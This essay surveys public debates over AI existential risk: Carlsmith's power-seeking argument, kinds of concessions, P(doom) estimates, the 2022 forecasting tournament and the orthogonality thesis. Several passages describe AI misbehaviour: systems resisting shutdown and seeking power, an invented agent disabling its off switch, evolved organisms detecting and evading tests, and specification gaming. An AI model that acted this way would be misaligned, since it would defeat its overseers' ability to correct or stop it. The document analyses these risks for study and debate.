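# What opponents conceded, and what they still dispute, in public debates about AI existential risk

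## The argument for AI catastrophe, and what counts as a concession

Since the 2000s, computer scientists, philosophers, economists and forecasters have argued in public over whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. Skeptics think such an outcome is very unlikely, while the concerned think it is likely enough that preventing it should be a priority. Participants often summarize their view as P(doom), the informal name for the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe.

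People who give the same probability of catastrophe can still disagree about most of the argument. One person might say 5 percent because she doubts that anyone will build dangerous machines this century, and another because he expects such machines within years but trusts engineers to control them. News of faster progress should change her estimate a great deal and his hardly at all. It also matters which claim a debater concedes, because he can give up one and keep his conclusion.

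### The chain of claims

The argument for catastrophe runs through seven claims:

1. AI can surpass human abilities.
2. It may do so soon.
3. Intelligence does not bring good goals with it.
4. Most goals give a capable system reason to resist shutdown and gain power.
5. Giving a system the intended goals is hard.
6. Mistakes may be impossible to correct.
7. Society may respond too late.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, worked out a version with probabilities attached. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argued from six premises about the period to 2070. Dangerous systems become feasible; people have strong incentives to build them; safe versions prove much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive; some deployed systems seek power in ways nobody intended, causing more than a trillion dollars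 of damage between them; this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and that loss is an existential catastrophe. (He defines the last term a little differently, as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures realistically open to civilization.)

Each premise takes the earlier ones as given, so the probabilities multiply. Carlsmith gave the first premise about 65 percent and the whole argument about 5 percent, which leaves roughly 8 percent for the other five premises together (0.05 divided by 0.65). A skeptic who fully conceded the first premise would therefore raise the total only from 5 percent to about 8, because most of Carlsmith's doubt is about the later premises.

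The case that AI can surpass humans starts from the physical limits of the brain. Neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern processor's clock runs about ten million times faster. A brain must also fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. These limits show that there is room above human ability, but not that anyone knows how to build AI that reaches it. People also disagree about what counts as surpassing humans. Strong AGI, the most demanding of the common terms, means AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, including learning and working autonomously, but faster and more cheaply. Carlsmith's argument requires only systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research, and that also make plans and understand how having power would affect those plans. Rejecting strong AGI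 therefore does not necessarily challenge his first premise.

How soon this happens matters more to the politics than to the logic of the argument, since the later claims would hold just as well in 2150. Speed matters to the argument mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so each improvement might speed up the next. Carlsmith points out that such loops can also peter out, and he thinks serious risk can arise without them. For other disputants, whether such a loop will occur is a crux, a question whose answer would change their view of the main issue. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, acknowledge in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives.

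The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If it is true, we can't count on very intelligent machines to see what is right and do it. But it doesn't show that bad goals are likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put it forward as a claim about what is possible in principle, and Carlsmith notes that intelligence and decent goals might still correlate strongly in practice. Skeptics also find the separation of intelligence from goals reassuring. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote that intelligence does not generate a drive for domination "any more than horns do", a line preserved in the transcript *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

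The concerned reply that no such drive is necessary. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share means such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with nearly any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stay switched on because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical generalisation with exceptions. He imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should serve. People may suffer, but the system is not trying to gain anything. His concern begins if the system breaks into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resists the engineers who come to remove it.

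Carlsmith's evidence in 2021 was thin. OpenAI had trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek, and they learned to seize and lock up blocks and ramps although OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding and finding. Carlsmith stresses that this simulated world was very simple. He also allows that training might teach systems never to consider power-seeking plans, though he thinks a system that understood the uses of power and reliably ignored them would be tricky to build.

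Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A misaligned system competently pursues something its designers did not want, unlike a trading program that tries to make money but misjudges a share price, which is simply incompetent. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) distinguishes two ways misalignment can happen. In specification gaming, the system learns the goal its designers wrote down, but that goal differs from the one they meant. In goal misgeneralization, the learned goal matches the intended one throughout training and differs only after deployment, so good behaviour in training cannot rule it out.

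Testing is harder still if a system can tell that it is being tested. Carlsmith recounts an example from the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from replicating too fast. Ofria measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted those that replicated too quickly. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and pause replication while it lasted. When he randomised the test's inputs, they evolved a way to evade detection some of the time. This deception evolved without anyone designing it and without anything resembling planning by the organisms.

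Most technologies became safe because engineers learned from accidents. When a bridge falls, the damage doesn't spread. Carlsmith worries that a capable AI system that seeks power would behave more like an escaped virus, copying itself and becoming harder to stop the longer it runs, so people might not survive the early errors that engineers normally learn from. But he considers it quite possible that humans would contain even a series of worsening failures, because such a system would face human institutions, other AI systems working for people, and its own need for money, hardware and secrecy.

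Carlsmith calls visible misbehaviour in weaker systems "warning shots", and he quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel's expectation that gradual progress would produce plenty of them before anything got out of hand. Carlsmith is less hopeful that people would react in time. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems will also produce fewer visible failures whether or not they are safer, and some companies and states will press on regardless, for profit or for fear of rivals. He compares climate change, which remains unsolved even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s. As counterexamples, he gives nuclear power and human cloning, from which societies have held back more than incentives alone would predict. With open-weight models, anyone can download,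 run and modify the trained parameters, so a developer who later finds a fault cannot recall the copies.

The argument so far concerns systems that act against human intentions. Misuse, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm, is a separate risk. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies scenarios in which all or almost all humans die by who intended the deaths: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. These categories help identify what a skeptic has conceded. A skeptic who agrees that terrorists could kill millions with an AI-designed pathogen has conceded a danger from individuals, but not that machines might resist shutdown.

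Skeptics dispute different steps of the argument, and some dispute none of them. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the view of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who dismisses the argument as unfalsifiable, and as self-contradictory because it imagines machines smart enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to follow a rule blindly. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes the objection that AI threatens humanity only through human frailty, which there are good reasons to work on anyway, so scenarios of machine takeover need little attention of their own. Someone could accept this objection and still think takeover possible, because it disputes only how much priority takeover deserves. The paper notes that the last step of the objection is open to debate.

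### The main exchanges

| Year | Participants | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Robin Hanson, economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI theorist | Series of posts on a shared blog |
| 2019 | LeCun and Russell, with Zador, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others | Facebook comment thread |
| 2021 | Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | Written online chat, published as a transcript |
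| 2023 | Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark against LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell | Munk debate on a Toronto stage |
| 2023 | Forecasters and AI specialists, some skeptical and some concerned | Structured collaboration with written forecasts |
| 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen (*AI 2027*) with Narayanan and Kapoor (*AI as Normal Technology*) | Jointly written essay |
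| 2026 | LeCun and Bengio | Public remarks at the India AI Impact Summit, New Delhi |

The formats reward different behaviour. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, the motion in Toronto was that AI research and development "poses an existential threat", which leaves a speaker little room to answer that the threat is small. The audience voted before and after the debate, and *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67 percent backed the motion at the start. But such a vote measures the listeners' views, so a swing in it is not a concession by any speaker. In the forecasters' collaboration, by contrast, people were asked to explain their numbers to one another. Many of its skeptics were superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. The 2025 essay went furthest, since its five principal authors and Nicholas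 Carlini, who convened them, rewrote the text until each of them could accept it.

### Five things that pass for concessions

In a debate between two invented speakers, Ana questions Ben, a skeptic who wrote in an article last year that no machine would ever resist being switched off unless somebody programmed it to. Ana describes an agent, trained only to finish its tasks, that disabled its own off switch. "Then I was wrong about that," says Ben. Ana asks what such an agent would do in charge of a power grid. "If a company handed one the grid, people could die," he says, "but no company will." When she presses him, he says, "Fine, suppose it has the grid. The engineers still cut its power at the wall." He adds that these systems need careful testing, as he also said in his article. Six months later, at home, he reads about some new experiments and writes that he now puts the chance of extinction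 at 1 percent, up from zero.

A hostile writer could list five remarks as concessions. Only the first is an outright concession, in which a speaker accepts a claim that the other side relied on and that the speaker had denied or resisted. Even that one covers only one step in the argument, and Ben remains a skeptic.

His answer about the company is a conditional concession, meaning he accepts that a conclusion would follow if a stated condition held, but doesn't accept that the condition holds. Such concessions are easy to overstate and easy to undervalue. Narayanan and Kapoor agree in Asterisk that strong AGI, developed and deployed within a decade, would not be normal at all, but they don't expect this to happen. Their forecast is no closer to their opponents', but they have publicly said which event would count against their view, and opponents can hold them to it.

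When Ben supposes that the agent has the grid, he is granting Ana's premise for the sake of argument, to show that her argument fails anyway. Zador did the same in the 2019 thread when he allowed that destroying humanity "might be a possible solution" for an omnipotent robot, then argued that such a robot would have countless other ways to protect its off switch. Anyone who quotes only the first half of such an argument misrepresents an objection as a concession.

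The remark about testing restates a view that Ben always held, so it doesn't count as a concession. It can still be news to the other side, and once both sides know they agree, they don't need to spend time debating the point.

A revised number is a real change of mind made outside the debate, and it is usually impossible to say whether the debate caused it. Carlsmith raised his own estimate from about 5 percent in April 2021 to more than 10 percent in May 2022, and announced it in an author's note in which he credited no opponent or argument. We can learn more about where the evidence points from a change like that than from anything said on a stage, but it isn't a point won in an exchange.

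### Four tests

Sorting real remarks into these kinds takes four checks. The first is to check the speaker's exact words, because listeners fill in much that speakers leave out. *Why They Disagree* reconstructs Andreessen's case from nine premises, six of which he never stated. Jonah Wilberg, a reader commenting on the Munk debate, asked whether one should conclude that LeCun "actually agrees that there is an existential risk", only a smaller one. The question is fair, but the concession in it is Wilberg's inference. Sometimes the transcript is also unreliable. Panda (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, quotes LeCun in New Delhi apparently allowing that machines will surpass human intelligence "at some point", but the transcribed sentence is so garbled that it can support very little alone.

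Whether a remark counts as a concession also depends on its context. At the same summit Bengio, one of the most prominent people worried about AI risk, called the idea of AGI reaching human level "meaningless". His reason, as Das reports in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills*, was that systems may be weak at some tasks and already dangerous at others, so waiting for an AGI moment would mean missing the danger. He was rejecting the milestone while still warning about the risk, although out of context his remark could seem to concede LeCun's complaint that AGI is overhyped.

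A remark is a concession only if it departs from the speaker's own earlier position. Zador agreed in 2019 that value alignment "is not a solved problem". That would be a concession if he had earlier called it solved or trivial, but objecting to the idea that intelligence breeds a drive for dominance, as he did, is not the same as saying either. The same test applies to people who are concerned about AI risk. Carlsmith's argument does not depend on a sudden leap in capabilities, which some earlier writers had treated as central, and a skeptic might count this as a concession. But Carlsmith says he never regarded the leap as essential, so his camp's emphasis has shifted without his conceding anything.

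The last question is whether the speaker stood by the statement, since people misspeak under pressure and some soon retract what they said. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported LeCun's view as of 1 October 2026, more than three years after the Munk debate. That view is hard to reconcile with the reading that he had quietly accepted the risk. But "zero concerns" could mean either that he thinks extinction is impossible or that he thinks it is too improbable to worry about.

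## Skeptics who grant a small but nonzero probability

LeCun has at least once put his view in terms of likelihood. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he calls any figure for P(doom) a wild guess but adds that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He doesn't say how likely he thinks nuclear war is, so the comparison doesn't give a number. It suggests that he grants doom some probability, because people seldom talk this way about things they consider impossible, but an event with zero probability would also be a lot less likely than nuclear war.

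LeCun's comparison with nuclear war is probably not a concession. By July 2023, according to the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023), he had called fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". Someone can call a fear ridiculous and still give it a tiny probability, so the two statements are compatible. Axios doesn't date the comparison, so nobody can show that his view changed.

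In June 2023, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, told the news agency AFP that existential threats from AI may currently be "overblown" (The Star, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, 2023). In *p(doom)*, published the same year, he wrote that he couldn't construct a realistic scenario in which everyone dies, but that his failure to imagine one proved little. He put the chance at neither 0 nor 100 percent and saw "no solid argument that the number is zero". In May 2025 he debated Liron Shapira, host of the *Doom Debates* podcast. In *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, Shapira described their disagreement as whether P(doom) is about 50 percent or less than 1 percent.

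Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus raised his estimate from "vanishingly unlikely" to "maybe 3%". He cited recent events at Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot Grok had produced antisemitic abuse that the company struggled to stop. Musk had also said that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it. Marcus considered these events alongside Musk's plans for billions of robots and the near-absence of regulation.

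Marcus had therefore accepted since at least 2023 that AI might cause extinction, and only his estimate of the risk changed in 2025. He credited events rather than Shapira's arguments for the change. He also did not adopt the full chain of claims about machines that seek power, since his scenario depends on a reckless owner with a poorly controlled system. He was slightly unclear about the outcome, too. He began by discussing literal extinction but closed by warning of "significant harm to the world", which could fall far short of it.

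The blogger Liam Robins, another of Shapira's debating partners, has moved further. He published a P(doom) of 3.38 percent in 2025, just after debating Shapira in front of an audience. A little over a year later, he raised his estimate to 17.42 percent in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026).

Some prominent skeptics have not given a specific probability. *Munk AI debate*, a commentary on the Toronto event, summarises Mitchell's position as saying that dangerous AI will "absolutely not happen in the foreseeable future". That is the commentator's wording, and it doesn't specify how long the foreseeable future is or what happens after it. Marcus notes in *p(doom)* that the psychologist Steven Pinker endorsed an argument by LeCun that we needn't worry about AI achieving dominance. But someone could endorse that argument while assigning the risk almost any low probability, including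 zero.

### The 2022 tournament

Remarks like these are hard to compare because speakers choose their own definitions and time spans. The Forecasting Research Institute gave all participants the same ones in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other sources. Over four stages, they refined their own forecasts and then discussed them in teams. Participants could win prizes for writing good explanations.

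Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others' answers most accurately scored highest.

The tournament counted as extinction any fall in the human population below 5,000, and as catastrophe the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Unlike Carlsmith's definition, neither covers a permanent loss of control that leaves most people alive. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

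| Outcome caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The superforecasters also gave nuclear weapons a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.074 percent chance of causing extinction. By their estimates, AI extinction is about ten times less likely than a nuclear catastrophe, but about five times more likely than nuclear extinction. LeCun's comparison resembles the first of these, so it is compatible with a risk many people would find alarming.

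Few of the superforecasters' doubts seem to be about whether artificial general intelligence will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume it would arrive by 2070, and defined it roughly as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour. Even then, the superforecasters who answered gave a median 1 percent chance of extinction by 2100, up from 0.225 percent. The median among the AI experts who answered rose from 2 percent to 6 percent.

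In giving the 0.38 percent figure, the superforecasters were stating a view that nobody had previously asked most of them to quantify, not conceding a point after argument. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share good arguments.

It is unclear how much to trust that view. Participants with the best reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk, and among the top fifth of superforecasters the median for extinction by 2100 was only 0.088 percent. But these scores measure skill at predicting other forecasters, which doesn't necessarily mean skill at predicting the future. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar points out that they are a small social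 group who have often discussed forecasts with one another. The two groups performed about equally well on the questions that have since resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledges in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

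### What the concession commits a skeptic to

Suppose a skeptic puts the chance that AI kills all eight billion people at 0.1 percent. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the number who would die:

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

Eight million is the average number of deaths, given a 999-in-1,000 chance that nobody dies and a 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone does. Marcus estimates that Covid killed about one person in a thousand, so someone who ranks dangers by expected deaths should take this one about as seriously as a repeat of that pandemic that was sure to happen.

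To support a policy, a skeptic who grants a 0.1 percent chance of extinction would also have to accept expected deaths as a good guide and believe that some measure reduces the risk without imposing too great a burden. A safety rule that cut the chance from 0.1 percent to 0.09 percent would save 800,000 lives in expectation. By granting the 0.1 percent, the skeptic gives up the claim that the danger deserves no attention, but can still oppose every proposed measure as ineffective or too burdensome.

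*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) grants that progress in AI is "perhaps increasing the probability" that a future system wipes out humanity, but denies that reducing this risk is a global priority, since priorities also depend on what else needs attention.

The tournament's organisers asked participants to make such a ranking by dividing an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among several risks. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when dividing $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything, and only in the survey after the tournament. Hadshar suggests that they considered AI underfunded at the margin, even though they thought it should get less money than nuclear risk overall.

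Their forecasts may help explain this choice. If every catastrophe short of extinction killed a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' medians would imply about 44 million expected deaths from AI by 2100 and about 37 million from nuclear weapons. The AI figure is higher, even though they rated a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely, because so much of the expected harm from AI comes from extinction. This arithmetic is only rough, since the order would reverse if nuclear wars typically killed much more than a tenth of humanity.

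Small probabilities of huge harms can also be used to justify almost anything. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternal reward outweighs any earthly sacrifice. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, because it also prevents all the lives that might have followed, then reducing the risk takes priority however unlikely extinction is.

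The example above doesn't depend on that move, because it counts only people now alive and one in a thousand is not a minute chance. If the skeptic's figure were one in a billion, the expected toll would be eight people, and the calculation would give no reason for drastic action. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even without counting future generations, a 1 percent chance of billions of deaths would support stopping AI development, so it matters a great deal whether the 1 percent estimate is reliable.

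An average can also hide how uncertain someone is. Suppose a person thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the risk is 10 percent, and otherwise puts it at 0.01 percent. Her average estimate is about 1 percent, although she thinks the lower figure is far more likely to be right. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that averages mislead like this when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. His best estimate for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6 percent. For someone who must act now and cares about expected deaths, the average is still the number to use. But if there is time to learn more, the spread matters, because research showing which figure is right could prevent much wasted effort or save many lives.

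### Whether anyone can justify the number

Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that the risk is zero. After considering three ways a forecaster could persuade a doubter, they argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the risk. They say a state must justify restricting people's freedom, and forecasters can't provide that justification.

People usually estimate risk from past cases, as insurers do when they predict car accidents from the records of millions of similar drivers. AI extinction has no such group of similar events, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that comparisons with animal extinctions or the industrial revolution are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them. Counting the deaths AI has already caused wouldn't help either, because, as titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*,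 any trend would describe today's technology and not the future systems people worry about.

Forecasters who have no past cases to count can sometimes use theory instead. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate from them how often large ones should occur. They can then use physics to estimate how large an impact must be to cause a global catastrophe. Forecasters have no comparable theory of technical progress and political decisions.

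That leaves personal judgment, which might still deserve trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor show why a record can't justify that trust when the event is very rare. In their example, two forecasters always know the true probability, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet if the events they forecast have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the two disagree on only about one event in a hundred.

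Even on those events, the better forecaster leads by only about a hundredth of a point each under the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts. Averaged over all events, the lead is about a ten-thousandth of a point. The two would have to make roughly a hundred million forecasts before that lead could be distinguished from luck, or about a trillion under the Brier score, which squares the errors.

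Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. A forecaster who says zero and is wrong receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score, which is a reason to err upwards. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons forecasters might err downwards, partly because they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

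A reader who commented on the essay asked whether the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader wanted those policies to help if the risk is high as well. The objection seems right to me, though limited in scope.

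The argument that weakens a 10 percent estimate also weakens a skeptic's 0.1 percent, so a skeptic who uses it can't cite the superforecasters to show that the danger is small.

Shapira replied more harshly in Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accusing Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a degree of confidence that anyone can hold about any event, including a unique one. But they had said they don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability. They object that these particular estimates are too poorly grounded to justify public policy, and a general defence of Bayesian reasoning doesn't answer that objection.

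### The case for stating numbers anyway

Karger's defence is more practical. He says politicians who hold hearings on AI risk already assume it is large enough to matter, but rarely say how large. Published forecasts give them a starting point, so they can say whether they are much more or much less worried than the forecasters and explain why. He compares the forecasts to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run for decades.

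Marcus made the related point in 2023 that being unable to estimate a danger does not protect us from it. He quoted Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student working on such estimates, who thinks a figure matters only because of the decisions it might change. A commenter on the essay, who identified themselves as the person Marcus had quoted, proposed starting with those decisions. If a government would do the same thing at every probability from 10 to 90 percent, and all plausible estimates fall in that range, it doesn't need a more precise estimate. This answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, since a very rough number can be enough. This approach helps less when the estimates fall on both sides of the probability at which the decision changes, as they do if that probability is 1 percent.

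People also interpret the same probability very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15 percent. They would use that term only for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a laboratory such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas the public hears it like a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own estimate is 10 to 20 percent, agrees with LeCun that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess.

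### Separating randomness from ignorance

Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks part of the trouble is that a single probability mixes two kinds of uncertainty, randomness and ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates them with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Which side lands face up is random, but you also don't know what the other three sides show.

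You have seen three of the die's six sides, and one has a star. The evidence that a star will come up therefore supports a figure of only 1/6, not the 1/3 you might infer from the visible sides. Lohn calls this figure Belief. Two sides have no star, so as many as four could have one, and he calls the resulting 4/6 Plausibility. The gap between the two figures measures your ignorance. If you saw every side, both would equal the ordinary probability.

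For AI risk, Lohn would divide an expert's confidence into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the certainty that it will happen, and Plausibility is Belief plus ignorance. He recovers a probability by dividing Belief by the sum of the two certainties.

Two people with very different probabilities might then agree about more than they realise. Lohn imagines a skeptic at 0.1 percent and a concerned expert at 25 percent, a gap similar to the one in a 2023 collaboration whose medians the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* gives as 0.12 and 20 percent. Both could have a Belief of 0.0005:

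| | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned expert | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

These two would agree on how strong the evidence for catastrophe is but differ over how much evidence there is against it and how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't claim that the real participants thought this way, and their reported arguments suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe. To find out where people disagree, he recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

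The answers would still be judgments, so the method doesn't supply the justification that Narayanan and Kapoor find missing. Lohn admits that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that different rules for combining experts can give strange and varied results. In one example, two experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. If they treat the remaining probability as unknown, their combined Belief is 32 percent and their Plausibility is 100 percent. If they assign the rest to no catastrophe, Belief falls to about 3 or 4 percent, and Plausibility is either 4 or 32 percent, depending on the rule.

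Skeptics might welcome a method that shows how little evidence there is for catastrophe, but it would also show how little there is against it. Lohn expects that when ignorance is high, the method could produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and lead governments to act more aggressively.

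## Machine goals and self-preservation: accepted in principle, disputed in practice

Several prominent skeptics accept one step in the argument for catastrophe, the orthogonality thesis that intelligence and goals can vary separately. They also use it as a reason not to fear intelligent machines.

### Skeptics who rely on orthogonality

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American on 26 September 2019, LeCun and Zador describe intelligence as a means of reaching goals that come from somewhere else. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which built survival instincts into even the simplest nervous systems. Among primates, intelligence also helped individuals dominate others, so people tend to assume that intelligence and dominance go together. LeCun and Zador point out that female orangutans don't seek dominance, and that female Asian elephants cooperate in close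 groups without a clear hierarchy. AI systems never went through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador think a machine's intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

Pinker reasons the same way in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, which he adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. He argues that a human-designed AI could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans. Two years later, in a conversation transcribed in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential* (2020), he told Russell they probably agreed that intelligence doesn't imply particular goals, "at least not by definition". Pinker had long held this view, so it wasn't a concession. Edge's *Fear our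 new robot overlords* (2016) quotes an almost identical passage from him.

Bostrom (2012) gives the standard statement of the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." That is, an agent's intelligence can vary independently of its goals. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. An agent could be very skilled at these and care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allows small exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. He also argues that even if some moral truths would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent could plan brilliantly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to understand them.

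The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, and Bostrom notes that a possible combination of goal and intelligence may still be hard to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that writers slide from "possible" to "likely", and gives the philosopher Stuart Armstrong as an example. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of Bostrom's thesis. He writes that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal, but also that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. A reader could take the second phrase to mean that all goals are about equally likely.

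According to the same critique, Armstrong's arguments refute only the opposite extreme, the idea that every superintelligence humans design would end up with one of a few goals. A skeptic can reject both extremes. She might agree that a superintelligence could have the goal of counting sand and still expect nearly all the machines companies build to have harmless goals.

Pinker's view that goals are separate from intelligence doesn't fit well with another of his arguments. In some stories, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. Pinker calls such stories self-refuting, partly because they require a brilliant AI to make elementary mistakes about what its instructions meant. He says that understanding a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence. But on his own view of goals, a machine could understand exactly what people meant and still pursue something else. Pinker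 must also assume that designers will succeed in giving the machine the goal of doing what they mean.

In 2020 he suggested another way reason could lead to good behaviour. People who want to persuade others can't insist that only their own interests count, because there is no logical difference between "me" and "you". This pushes them towards something like the Golden Rule, but only if they depend on how others treat them. Bostrom had already warned against relying on such reasons to keep a machine safe. A machine whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible might cooperate with humans while that produces the most digits, then turn on them when it no longer does.

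### Mitchell's objection

Unlike LeCun and Pinker, Mitchell doubts that intelligence can be separated from goals. In 2019 Russell had asked what would happen if a superintelligent climate-control system decided to restore carbon dioxide levels by reducing the human population to zero. In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019), Mitchell replied that no generally intelligent machine would behave this way. She argued that general intelligence requires common sense, values and social judgement, which would temper how the machine pursued its objectives. She also argued that people could not simply insert those objectives, because they would develop along with the rest of the machine's intelligence as it lived among people.

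She wrote that she "can't prove it" but believes general intelligence can't be separated from the supposed shortcomings of human thought, such as emotions and biases. Three years later, in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she wrote that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of a superintelligence that has no goals of its own and waits for humans to supply them.

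Mitchell's evidence comes from humans, and Bostrom had argued that human minds are very similar to one another compared with the full range of possible minds. Qualities that always occur together in people might not do so in machines. Bostrom also uses "intelligence" more narrowly than Mitchell does, to mean skill at prediction and planning, so she could be right about intelligence in her sense without refuting him. The risk depends on whether a machine with only that skill could be dangerous.

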